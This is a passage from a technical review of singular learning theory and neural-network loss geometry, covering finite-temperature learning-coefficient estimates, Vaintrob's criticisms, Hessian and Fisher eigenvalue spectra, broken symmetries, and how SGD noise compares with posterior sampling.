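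When directions act separately, λ(ε) at the loss that training reached shows which of them are still loosely constrained, and both theories give the same result. The loss scale is less informative when directions interact, because two networks with the same excess loss can then lie in quite different parts of parameter space, depending on whether training samples by volume or follows the slope from its starting point.

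### What practical estimates respond to

Researchers who estimate λ for large networks already work at a finite loss scale, because their random walks around the trained weights have a temperature. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) ask which patterns in the training data such an estimate can detect. They start from a table of the probability of each possible continuation after each possible context. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns called modes, each with a singular value that measures its size. In a large collection of text, one mode, with a singular value of 46, links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the word "to". Another, with a singular value of 22, links opening brackets to closing ones.

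Rare patterns have small singular values. If one word always follows a context and never occurs anywhere else, the pair forms a mode by itself, and its singular value is the square root of the context's probability. A context with a probability of one in a million gives a singular value of 0.001. Chen and Murfet drop all modes with singular values below a cutoff. They define the effective distribution as the probability distribution closest to the original among those the remaining modes can express.

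Their main theorem compares two estimates of λ near the same trained weights, one on the real data and one on the effective distribution. Suppose that, wherever the random walk goes, switching between the two distributions changes the loss by less than B and its gradient by less than A. If the walk has a constant step size and the samples are large enough, the estimates very probably differ by no more than about

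nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

Here β is the inverse temperature of the walk, γ is the strength of the pull back to the trained weights, M bounds the curvature, and Q bounds the slope of the loss. For a language model with 6.9 billion weights, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and they consider Q below 10 realistic. If M were 15, the bound would be about 6.7A + 20B. Small patterns that change the loss by less than 0.01 would then contribute at most 0.2 through the second term.

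It isn't surprising that a random walk behaves similarly on two nearly identical loss functions. The premise that real networks are insensitive to small patterns is more interesting, but Chen and Murfet support it with plausibility arguments, not measurements of A or B. They argue that a network with limited capacity cannot memorize every rare pair, and that it probably has to learn coarse distinctions before finer ones.

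The theorem also requires γ to exceed nβM, so with these settings the curvature must stay below 30 everywhere on the walk. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite an estimate of 150 for an image network with 270,000 weights. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is still below that estimate but of the same order of magnitude.

That condition has a cost. With the pull included, a quadratic direction with curvature h adds

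½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, provided the walk is long enough. Whenever γ exceeds nβh this is less than 1/4, so under the theorem's conditions no quadratic direction contributes even half of its true 1/2. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.016 and one with a curvature of 0.01 adds less than 0.0002, even less than in the Patterning experiment.

Temperature sets the loss scale because a walk with inverse temperature β mostly visits weights whose excess loss along each direction is around 1/(nβ) or less. When nβ is 10, this is about 0.1. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.001, the estimate rises from 1/4 towards 1/2 only once nβ reaches around 10¹². Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a dial for resolution. A colder walk resolves smaller modes, so rarer word pairs begin to add to the estimate.

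Their result may also explain why the estimates work on language models. The method assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, and for large models they probably aren't. They could still be close to a minimum of the simplified loss, which contains only the patterns the network has learned. Chen and Murfet say this is not a complete explanation.

### Vaintrob's criticism

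Dmitry Vaintrob gives the most detailed criticism of singular learning theory on this point in his post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, whose full title adds that it is not *the* thermodynamic theory. He accepts Watanabe's theorem but doubts that networks of realistic size get anywhere near enough data for its prediction to become exact, because in the worst case the amount needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

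Vaintrob first argues that singularities are fragile. The theorem requires the loss to be exactly singular in the limit of infinite data, and almost any small change to a singular function makes it non-singular. For example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ has a zero-loss coefficient of 1/4 at c = 0, but 1/2 for every other value of c, however small. He lists several ways real networks would deviate slightly from exact singularity, including the approximation of polynomials by sigmoid units and limited numerical precision. Exact symmetries of the architecture survive these deviations, but he thinks the symmetries account for little of the measured degeneracy.

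He concedes that this argument is not strong by itself, since a theory can work well in practice long before its guarantees apply. An approximately singular loss would be good enough if its small terms were far smaller than its large ones. There would then be a range of loss scales where only the large terms matter, and λ(ε) would stay constant across it. His second argument is that in realistic cases there is no such gap in size between the terms.

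His example is a network that multiplies two weight matrices to reproduce a fixed target matrix. The Bayesian solution depends only on the target's singular values. If some of them are exactly zero, singular learning theory gives the right answer once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. Vaintrob points out that factorizing a weight matrix from a real network, as practitioners do in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), resembles this problem. Most of the singular values of such matrices roughly follow a power law, with the ith value proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5.

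If a thousand singular values follow a power law with α = 0.4, the 100th is 0.1585, the 101st is 0.1579, and even the last is 0.063. Applying the theory requires choosing a cutoff, treating every value above it as large and setting every value below it to zero. With the cutoff after the 100th value, the 900 discarded values hold 47% of the total sum of squares, so the simplified target does not approximate the real one. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction then fails completely, including for the power with which the free energy grows. However, he leaves out most of the mathematics and allows that the part of the spectrum that doesn't follow a power law might matter more, or that matrix factorization might be a poor model of learning in general.

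The sloppy spectra described earlier lack a gap for the same reason. For the same 48 directions and a standard normal prior, the Bayesian estimate of λ is about 8 at n = 100, 12 at n = 1,000 and 16 at n = 10,000. It approaches its limit of 24 only when n is well above a million. Nothing in this example is singular, and the estimate at each n reflects how many directions the data have resolved.

In his other main example, a network learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Vaintrob relies on a paper that uses mean-field theory, which treats the network's units like the particles of a gas. To a first approximation, each unit draws its incoming weights at random from one fixed distribution, and the output is approximately right because the errors of many units average out. The free energy then grows with the number of units, and each unit contributes an amount given by a numerical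 integral. This integral is not a ratio of whole numbers, so it cannot be a learning coefficient in Watanabe's sense, which is always such a ratio. Vaintrob says that experiments confirm the mean-field prediction and that it holds until n is exponentially large in the number of units.

Mean-field theories can also predict the sudden transitions that proponents of singular learning theory often cite as evidence for it. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Mingard and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of the posterior of two-layer networks. The theory reduces to kernel ridge regression at infinite width, but at finite width it predicts a phase transition at which the network abruptly aligns with the function it is learning. An abrupt change during learning is therefore not by itself evidence that singularities caused it.

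Vaintrob accepts the measurements. In *The generalization phase diagram* he calls the use of tempering one of the theory's most valuable contributions. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, his study with Nina Panickssery, uses the same estimator and finds that the estimate tracks the description length of the learned algorithm. He would prefer to call the estimated λ heat capacity, its name in physics, because it measures the same thing whether or not a singularity is nearby. He agrees that degeneracy at a finite loss scale matters, and rejects only the claim that the geometry of exact minima explains it.

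### A network that learns to output zero

In a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob tries to make his case in a setting where singular learning theory should do best. The network has one input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and 128 tanh units. It outputs the sum of a·tanh(wx) over the units, so it has 256 weights, and the target is zero for every input. If all the outgoing weights a are zero, the output is zero for any incoming weights w. Reaching zero loss therefore requires constraining at most 128 weights, so λ is at most 64, and Vaintrob takes 64 to be the true limit.

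Vaintrob then estimates how much of this is visible at a finite n. The network's output can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are convenient building blocks for functions of a normally distributed variable. The loss is the sum of their squared coefficients, which decay very quickly, at a rate that depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point where tanh becomes infinite. That distance is π/2, so for incoming weights of up to 1 the kth squared coefficient is roughly exp(−π√k). Coefficients whose squares are far below 1/n don't affect the posterior. Only odd values of k occur, so with a million examples about ten coefficients matter and the estimated λ can't be much above 5. For 128 coefficients to matter, n would have to be about 7 × 10²¹. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment the estimate grew roughly as the square of log n, which agrees with this analysis, but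 he warns that sampling at such low temperatures is notoriously finicky.

The weak point is the limit of 64. Suppose all 128 incoming weights are smaller than some δ. The output is then a series in x, x³, x⁵ and so on, whose terms shrink as δ, δ³, δ⁵. Let the outgoing weights cancel the first K terms, and choose δ just small enough that the rest fall below the loss scale. The volume of all such weights shrinks with the exponent

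(128 + K² + K) / (4K + 2)

For each K, the exponent is an upper bound on the true λ. It is 64 for K = 0, which is Vaintrob's figure, 21.7 for K = 1, 10 for K = 3, and 5.65 for K = 11. The bound at K = 11 is less than a tenth of the value he assumed.

Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, questions the example and its bound on λ in a comment, and seems to be raising the same problem. According to another comment under the post, λ is "similarly low" for some other activation functions, such as theta functions.

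With the lower limit, the example no longer supports the post's main conclusion. By the same count of coefficients, the estimate could reach 5.65 at about three million examples, an ordinary amount of data. The count gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the estimate levels off there. The arguments about fragility and missing gaps don't depend on this example.

### Does the result on small patterns answer him?

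One reader of the post replied that Chen and Murfet's paper deals with exactly the phenomenon Vaintrob describes. The reader also objected that Vaintrob conflates taking the limit of infinite data with using the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible data. One can use the population loss and still study it at a finite scale, as with λ(ε).

The paper answers the argument from fragility, at least for the estimates. If an estimate can't detect patterns below a certain size, small discrepancies in the true loss can't invalidate it, so it doesn't matter whether the true loss is exactly singular. The simplified loss might be singular where the true one isn't.

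The lack of a gap in the singular values is a harder problem. Chen and Murfet prove that the estimate is about the same for the true loss and the simplified one. They don't prove that it equals the learning coefficient of the simplified loss, which is unlikely because the strong pull towards the trained weights makes every quadratic direction contribute less than half its proper value. Their theorem also doesn't determine a cutoff. If the singular values fall off gradually, each temperature has a different cutoff and a different simplified loss. Chen and Murfet remark that colder walks bring in ever rarer word pairs, which fits Vaintrob's picture of an estimate that keeps rising.

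Repeating the random walk at many temperatures could separate the two cases. Vaintrob proposes this in *Memorization-generalization in practice* as a way to measure the learning coefficient he defines for each level of precision, much like λ(ε), in *The memorization-generalization spectrum and learning*. He expected the estimate to stay mostly flat for simple algorithms, with jumps at the temperatures where the noise wipes out one of the network's circuits. Singular learning theory also needs flat stretches, because a single λ describes the network over a range of loss scales only where the estimate is flat. If the estimate climbed steadily instead, a value measured at one temperature would tell us little about the value at any other, including the temperature that matches the loss at which training stopped. Chen and Murfet note that, for transformers, researchers have hardly varied the temperature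 except to find settings at which the sampler runs well.

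## Whether low-curvature directions are exactly flat or nearly flat

Each near-flat direction adds 1/2 to the zero-loss learning coefficient, while an exactly flat one adds nothing, so the coefficient depends heavily on how many of a network's low-curvature directions are only nearly flat. Measured spectra give only partial information about that number.

### What the spectra look like

The spectrum of a matrix is the full list of its eigenvalues. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessian spectra and found a mass of eigenvalues at zero and a group of separate eigenvalues that depend on the data. Replacing images of handwritten digits with random patterns changed the distribution both before and after training.

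Later measurements resolve part of that mass. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari found in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (2022) that the eigenvalues of both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix drop sharply at first and then spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over an enormous range. Bauer and colleagues saw much the same in ResNet20, an image network with about 270,000 weights, trained until it classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. It has about ten stiff directions, one for each category. Below them, the density of eigenvalues h is nearly proportional to 1/h, so there are about as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. Bauer's group saw no obvious limit to how soft the directions can get.

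Eigenvalues that follow this pattern are small but positive, which would make their directions nearly flat. But the pattern covers only the eigenvalues researchers can measure, and the smallest ones are the hardest to measure.

### Why tiny eigenvalues are hard to tell from zero

A network with 410,880 weights has a Hessian with 169 billion entries, which take up about 1.35 terabytes in double precision. Researchers usually avoid storing it. Instead, they multiply it by chosen vectors, which takes little more computation than a few gradients, and extract the largest eigenvalues from the results. This method can't recover the smallest eigenvalues, hundreds of thousands of which are crowded near zero.

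Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a small eigenvalue is exactly zero. The error in a computed eigenvalue is roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and in single precision it is around a ten-millionth of it. Along a direction with curvature that small, plain gradient descent at the largest stable learning rate still has 82% of the distance to the minimum left after a million steps. So when an eigenvalue is smaller than the rounding error, whether it is exactly zero usually makes little difference to the final weights.

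Estimating the Fisher matrix from a sample can make nonzero eigenvalues appear to be zero. Bauer and colleagues used 1,500 images and ten categories, so their estimate has at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues. The other 255,000 are zero in the estimate, whatever their true values are.

The opposite error also occurs, because an exact symmetry can have nonzero Hessian curvature if training stopped short of a minimum. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate this with the loss

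L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

which is constant on every circle around the origin. At the minimum (1, 0), the curvature in the y direction is zero. At (1.1, 0) it is 0.84, because a straight step in the y direction leaves the circle and moves outward, where the loss is higher. At (0.9, 0) it is −0.76. A small positive Hessian eigenvalue is therefore no proof that a direction is only nearly flat. The Fisher matrix doesn't have this problem. A function-preserving symmetry leaves every output unchanged, so the Fisher curvature along it is zero at any weights, whether or not training has finished.

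### Where low curvature comes from

Exact symmetries produce directions with exactly zero curvature. Besides the rescaling of ReLU units, Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, mention duplicate units. If two units have the same incoming weights, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. They also mention units that give the same output for every training example, such as a ReLU unit that never switches on. Small changes to such a unit's incoming weights don't affect the training outputs, but the unit might switch on for a new input.

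Exact zeros also appear when there are too few training examples to constrain all the weights. A classifier with m categories predicts m probabilities that sum to one, so each example constrains at most m − 1 combinations of weights. Sun and Nielsen prove that with N examples, the Fisher matrix has at most (m − 1)N nonzero eigenvalues. If the network has more weights than that, the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero.

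Some eigenvalues must be exactly zero when a network has more weights than its training examples impose constraints. People often describe this condition as having more weights than examples, but one example can impose several constraints. Bauer and colleagues use the looser description to explain why they expect some true zeros. ResNet20 has 270,000 weights, more than the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but with ten categories those images can impose 450,000 constraints, nine per image, so the count doesn't force any eigenvalue to be zero. It does force zeros in a network that Yang and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. That network has about 0.8 million weights and at most 540,000 constraints, so at least a quarter of a million of its Fisher eigenvalues are exactly zero. For a language model that trains on more words than it has weights, the count again forces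 none.

An input that varies little produces a small but positive curvature, as in the earlier sensor-reading example. The curvature is exactly zero only if the input doesn't vary at all. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the loss doesn't depend on the weights attached to it.

Confident predictions lower the curvature in every direction. In a two-category classifier, an example contributes to the Fisher matrix in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one category. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. As training continues, even high-curvature directions can become nearly flat, but their curvature never reaches zero.

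The remaining cause is a symmetry that the network has only approximately.

| Cause | Curvature on the training data | Answers on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | zero | unchanged |
| Too few training examples | zero | can change |
| Unit inactive on every training example | zero | can change |
| Input that varies little | small, or zero if it never varies | can change |
| Approximate symmetry | small | can change |

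The earlier example of w⁴ has a counterpart in networks with smooth units such as tanh. When the incoming weights of two duplicate units change in opposite directions so that the effects cancel to first order, the Fisher curvature is zero, but the loss rises as the fourth power of the change.

### Breaking the symmetries of a linear network

Kühn and Rosenow argue that most of the low-curvature mass in fully connected networks consists of approximate symmetries. They begin with a network that has N inputs, N hidden units, C outputs and no ReLU. Its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix M,

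W₂M⁻¹ · MW₁x = W₂W₁x

so one can replace W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ without changing the output. M has N² entries, which gives N² independent flat directions. The network has N² + NC weights, and the remaining NC directions correspond to the entries of the product W₂W₁, which is all that the network computes. With 20 inputs and three outputs, 400 of the 460 directions are exactly flat.

They then switch on the nonlinearity gradually. Each hidden unit leaves a positive input unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0 and has ordinary ReLU units at ε = 1.

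Suppose two hidden units receive inputs z₁ and z₂ and have outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ to one output. If the incoming weights change so that z₁ becomes z₁ + δz₂, and a₂ falls by δa₁, the two changes cancel in the linear network, so this is a symmetry. With the nonlinearity, they still cancel for small δ when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. When the signs differ, the output changes by ±εδa₁z₂. For squared error, the curvature is the average square of the output change per unit step, so it grows as ε². The table assumes independent normal inputs z₁ and z₂ with variance 1, incoming weight vectors of length 1, and a₁² = 1/20, a typical size for a layer of 20 units.

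| Strength ε | Curvature along the symmetry direction | Curvature along a₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.5 |

With full ReLU, the curvature along the former symmetry is about twenty times lower than along the outgoing weight, a modest difference compared with the millionfold ranges in measured spectra. Combinations of many such changes can have much lower curvature, but a single broken symmetry doesn't give a direction extremely low curvature.

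Kühn and Rosenow tracked every Hessian eigenvalue of the network with 460 weights. They set its weights equal to those of the network that generated the correct answers, so the loss is zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. Of the 400 eigenvalues that are zero at ε = 0, 20 belong to the rescaling symmetries and remain zero at every ε. Almost all the others grow as ε² until ε = 1. Three depart from this scaling and join the stiff group, because ReLU outputs are positive on average, which adds one stiff direction for each network output.

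For normally distributed inputs, they also derive an exact formula for the Hessian of this two-layer network:

H = (1 − ε/2)² H_linear + (ε/2)² H_absolute

H_absolute is the Hessian of the same network with units that output the absolute value of their input. H_linear is zero along the former symmetry directions, so any curvature there comes from H_absolute. At full ReLU both coefficients are ¼, so the nonlinearity is no longer a small correction, although Kühn and Rosenow call the symmetries weakly broken. The curvature along these directions stays low only because H_absolute happens to be small there.

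With a second hidden layer, the eigenvalues still start out proportional to ε², but most stop scaling this way before ε reaches 1. The smallest positive ones appear to follow higher powers of ε, so they stay closer to zero while the nonlinearity is weak.

The edges of the input can break symmetries in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, even without ReLU. Kühn and Rosenow give an example with 201 weights and no nonlinearity. When the input wraps around at the edges, the network has 11 exact symmetry directions. Without the wrapping, only the rescaling symmetry is exact, but the 11 eigenvectors with the lowest curvature still lie almost entirely within the space of the original 11 directions. A random direction would overlap with that space by about 5%.

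### The test on CIFAR-10

These examples use artificial data and perfect minima, so Kühn and Rosenow also tested the trained CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights described earlier. It has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs, and it classifies about 53% of the test images correctly, which is normal for such a simple network. They measured how much the network's Hessian eigenvectors overlap with the space of flat directions in its linear copy, which has no ReLU. An overlap of 1 means that the eigenvector lies entirely within that space.

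The copy's 900 stiff directions correspond to 100 highly variable input directions times nine independent outputs. Its flat directions take up so much of the weight space that even a random vector has an overlap of 0.998 with them, so an overlap near 1 is weak evidence. The stiff directions are more informative. In the ReLU network, the 900 stiffest eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the copy's flat space, except for nine that reflect the positive average output of ReLU units. Beyond the 900th, the overlap rose to nearly 1.

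Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. They inferred the rest from what they call coverage, the share of the copy's 900 stiff dimensions that these 5,000 eigenvectors span. Coverage was about 95%, compared with about 1.2% for 5,000 random directions. The remaining 5%, equivalent to 45 dimensions, is spread over the other 405,880 eigenvectors, so their average overlap with the flat space must be about 0.9999.

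This is strong evidence that nearly all the soft eigenvectors lie along directions that would be flat if the network had no ReLU. But coverage doesn't measure their curvature with ReLU, which could be anything below the 5,000th eigenvalue, including zero.

The sharp boundary at 900 comes partly from how Kühn and Rosenow prepared the images. They rescaled the 100 most variable input directions, which hold 90% of the total variance, to equal variance. With the original variances, the eigenvalues show no break at the 900th, the overlap rises gradually and coverage falls to 88%. The variation of the inputs and the broken symmetries then both affect the spectrum, so it is hard to tell which of them made a given eigenvalue small.

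### How far the linear count applies to the ReLU network

The copy's flat directions consist of 383,232 symmetries and 26,748 directions that depend on inputs that barely vary. The second number depends on the choice to keep 100 input directions, and keeping 200 would lower it to 25,848 and double the stiff directions to 1,800.

The larger number doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on removing ReLU. Kühn and Rosenow break it down as follows:

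- 32,768 directions come from inserting a matrix and its inverse at each of the two hidden layers.
- 128 come from adding the same amount to all ten outputs, which has no effect on the predicted probabilities.
- 350,336 are changes to the first layer that never reach the predictions.

The last group makes up 91% of the total because the copy is only a linear classifier. Its predictions depend on nine combinations of the 128 units in the first hidden layer, and the other 119 combinations can take any values without changing them. In the real network, ReLU switches different units on for different images, so all 128 can influence the predictions. Two sets of weights that differ only along one of these 350,336 directions give the same linear classifier but can give different ReLU networks.

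Only 384 of the 383,232 symmetries are certain to remain exact in the trained network: the 128 shifts of the outputs and one rescaling for each of the 256 hidden units. For the others, the count shows how many directions would be flat in a simpler network, and the overlap test shows that the real network's soft directions lie among them. Neither result proves that moving along these directions leaves the real network's answers unchanged on new inputs.

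### Inputs and labels

Yang and colleagues trace the small eigenvalues to the inputs. They prove that, for both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, the eigenvalues sum to at most the total variation of the inputs times a factor that depends on the size of the weights. They extend this to single layers in a second theorem. Suppose a layer feeds three uncorrelated features, with mean squares of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, into 100 units. Up to a constant factor, at most 100 of the layer's eigenvalues can exceed 0.01, and at most 200 can exceed 0.0001.

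Both theorems give only upper limits, so they explain why many eigenvalues must be small but don't show whether any are exactly zero. Yang and colleagues' effective dimension doesn't show this either. It is the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a cutoff that falls as the number of examples grows. For the MNIST network it is about 2,400, or 0.3% of the weights, and the remaining eigenvalues may be zero or nonzero but below the cutoff.

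Their experiments support the link between inputs and curvature. Networks trained on unusual datasets whose inputs lack the wide range of variances also lack the wide range of Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow's results with and without equalized variances agree with this. But uneven inputs are not the only possible cause, because Mao and colleagues point out that the smoothness argument for hyper-ribbons gives geometrically decaying Fisher eigenvalues even when the input is a single number.

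Bauer and colleagues found that the labels also affect the distribution of eigenvalues. They trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 to a perfect fit twice, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled among the images. With correct labels, moderate eigenvalues became rarer during training and the tail of small ones grew. With shuffled labels, moderate and large eigenvalues became more common and the very smallest became rarer. A plausible reason is that a network can fit correct labels using patterns that many images share, but has to memorize images individually to fit shuffled labels, which constrains more combinations of weights.

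The images and the architecture were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference alone. Exact symmetries can't explain it either, because rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the output unchanged whatever the labels are, so the Fisher eigenvalue for that direction stays at zero. The directions that became stiffer or softer depending on the labels must therefore have been nearly flat rather than exactly flat. This is the most direct evidence of near-flat directions in a realistic trained network, though the estimate covers at most 15,000 of the 270,000 dimensions. A difference in confidence between the runs could also account for some of the shift, because both ended with practically zero loss, where p(1 − p) is tiny and a small difference in final loss would rescale the whole spectrum.

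### How many directions are nearly flat

The question has been fully answered only for small models. Kühn and Rosenow's two-layer ReLU network has 63 stiff directions, 377 with small positive curvature and 20 that are exactly flat, so about 95% of its low-curvature directions are nearly flat. Bauer and colleagues found the opposite in a linear recurrent network, where 100 units feed their outputs back to one another through 10,000 connections. About 9,900 directions are redundant, and the 100 eigenvalues that are clearly nonzero span roughly five orders of magnitude. Nonlinearity probably explains the difference, since it breaks most of a linear network's symmetries.

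The evidence for the trained CIFAR-10 network is much less complete. 384 directions are provably exactly flat, and Kühn and Rosenow measured the 5,000 largest eigenvalues. No measurement shows whether the remaining 405,496 eigenvalues (98.7% of the total) are zero or slightly positive. Most are probably positive. A Fisher eigenvalue is zero only if moving along its direction leaves the predictions for all 50,000 training images unchanged to first order, and the images can impose more constraints than there are weights. Inactive units could still add many exact zeros, since each first-layer unit that stayed off for every training image would account for 3,200 of them.

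The zero-loss learning coefficient λ depends strongly on whether the undecided directions are exactly flat or nearly flat. It would be about 205,000 if they all had positive curvature at a minimum, and 13,824 if the symmetries of the linear copy were exact in the trained network. The measured part of the spectrum is compatible with both values, which is another reason to measure degeneracy at a finite loss scale.

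All of these networks are image classifiers or small artificial models, so it is uncertain how well the proportions apply to language models. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to operate in the fully connected blocks of transformers, though they didn't test one. Attention layers should also have some exact symmetries, because they multiply certain pairs of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. For example, an attention head might compare words using two 768-by-64 weight matrices. Inserting any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and its inverse between them doesn't change the result, provided that nothing else, such as a position-dependent rotation, comes between the two. That makes 4,096 of the two matrices' 98,304 directions exactly flat, or about 4%.

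The undecided eigenvalues matter much less for where the weights end up after training. Kühn and Rosenow trained the CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 32, with a learning rate that started at 0.005 and fell by a fifth after each epoch. The effective training time is about 39, or about 390 if momentum speeds up the soft directions tenfold. They also used weight decay, which adds 0.0002 to every curvature, so even the exact symmetries were not quite flat in the loss that training minimized. The reported Hessian excludes this term. The quadratic formula predicts that, over an effective time of 390, a direction with no curvature apart from weight decay would keep about 92% of its initial gap, and one with a curvature of 0.0001 before weight decay would keep about 89%.

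## Whether stochastic training settles along near-flat directions

These percentages come from a formula without noise. The random batches in stochastic gradient descent add noise, which might move the weights along directions where the slope is too weak to do so. If it moved them far enough, the final weights would no longer depend on the starting weights and might be distributed much like the posterior. Whether this happens depends on how strong the noise is along each direction and how long training lasts.

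### Why the noise is weakest where the loss is flattest

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Its covariance matrix describes how strong it is along each direction. For a single weight with output f, correct answer y and the penalty ½(f − y)², one example contributes the gradient

(f − y) f′

Suppose the remaining errors f − y are random, with variance σ², and unrelated to f′. The variance of this gradient is then σ² times the average of (f′)². Near a minimum that average is the curvature h, and using batches of B examples divides the variance by B:

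noise variance ≈ (σ²/B) × h

By the same argument, the noise covariance for many weights is proportional to the Hessian. The noise along a direction with h = 0.0001 is typically a hundredth as large as along one with h = 1. There is no noise along an exact symmetry, because the loss on every batch has zero slope in that direction.

The proportionality is only approximate when errors are larger on some kinds of input than on others. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, call it an empirical observation and add a small constant so that some noise remains where h is zero. The noise also depends on σ². If a network fits every training example perfectly, the noise disappears in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the random movement associated with each pattern stops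 once such a network has learned that pattern, unless the labels contain noise. An image classifier with zero training loss therefore has almost no gradient noise. A language model usually keeps some, because the next word is rarely certain.

### The noise that posterior sampling needs

Langevin dynamics, the standard way to sample a posterior by small steps, adds equally strong random noise in every direction. Along a quadratic direction, if the gradient noise has variance s, the weight's long-run variance is about

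ηs/(2h)

With equal noise, this variance is proportional to 1/h, as in the posterior. With batch noise, s is σ²h/B, so h cancels and the variance is ησ²/(2B) along every direction. In both cases, the variance builds up in proportion to 1 − exp(−2ht), where t is the effective training time. The table shows the resulting spread (standard deviation) among runs that start at the minimum, relative to the spread at h = 1.

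| Curvature h | Equal noise, long run | Equal noise, t = 100 | Batch noise, long run | Batch noise, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.3 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 14 | 1 | 0.14 |

In the quadratic model, noise doesn't close the average gap to the minimum any faster, and the gap still shrinks as exp(−ht). For η = 0.001, σ = 1 and one example per batch, a run that started one unit from the minimum at h = 0.0001 is still 0.99 away after 100,000 steps, with a spread of only 0.003.

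Ignashin's group derived the same constant long-run variance directly from the training steps and tested it on NanoGPT, a small language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 runs from the same trained weights and measured the spread along the 20 stiffest directions at three learning rates. At each learning rate, the variance levelled off at about the same value regardless of curvature, and that value was proportional to the learning rate. This result is hard to reconcile with equal noise, which would give stiffer directions a smaller variance.

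Their theory predicts that the variance along near-flat directions keeps growing throughout training without reaching a steady state. They observed this in a smaller model whose full Hessian they could compute, but they did not measure such directions in the larger one. All 50 runs began at the same point, so the experiment also can't show whether runs from different starting weights would converge.

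Ignashin and colleagues also find that Langevin approximations can predict a steady state where none exists. If the curvature varies between batches with mean h and variance Γ, the weight's variance stays finite only when ηΓ is less than h(2 − ηh), where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001 and h = 0.0001, the weight's variance grows without limit once Γ exceeds 0.2.

### Runs that reach the most degenerate point and runs that stick

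*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) compares stochastic gradient descent with the posterior on losses simple enough to plot. Each model multiplies its input by a polynomial Q of one or two weights. The targets are pure noise, so the best output is zero and the loss is Q² apart from constants.

| Loss | Where the posterior concentrates | What the runs did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w₀ | almost all left −w₀ for w₀ |
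| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | w₀ | none that began near −w₀ left it |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | the origin | moved slowly along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | the origin | stopped on the line w₁ = 0, far from the origin |

The loss in the top row has an ordinary quadratic minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. Corlouer did 10,000 runs of 500 steps each, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The number of runs near −w₀ fell exponentially. The post presents this as agreement with singular learning theory.

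A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too high for the sharper minimum. For the loss as written, the curvature at −w₀ is 2(2w₀)⁴, or 336, and gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.006. Runs reportedly escaped only when η was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above 1.6, which fits the stability limits of 0.006 for η and, at η = 0.01, 1.58 for w₀. (The post also writes the batch loss with a factor of ½, which would double the limit on η and fit the thresholds less well.) Batch size, which controls the noise, had little effect. The degenerate minimum has zero curvature, so it is stable at any learning rate.

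In the second row, both minima are degenerate and the noise vanishes at both. The runs stay in the basin where they start, even though the posterior eventually puts almost no mass near −w₀.

The two-dimensional losses show how noise can move weights along a valley. Near the line w₁ = 0, the loss in the third row is about w₂⁴w₁². The average slope on the line itself is zero, but batch noise pushes w₁ off the line, and there the loss slopes towards the origin. If the noise keeps the average of w₁² at v, the movement along the line is

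dw₂/dt ≈ −4v w₂³

At a learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 20, v is about 0.0005. A run that starts at w₂ = 1 is still at 0.91 after 5,000 steps and needs about 2.5 million steps to reach 0.1. This fits the runs in the post, which approached the origin slowly and had not reached it after 5,000 steps. Because v is proportional to η, the distance covered depends on η² times the number of steps, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed.

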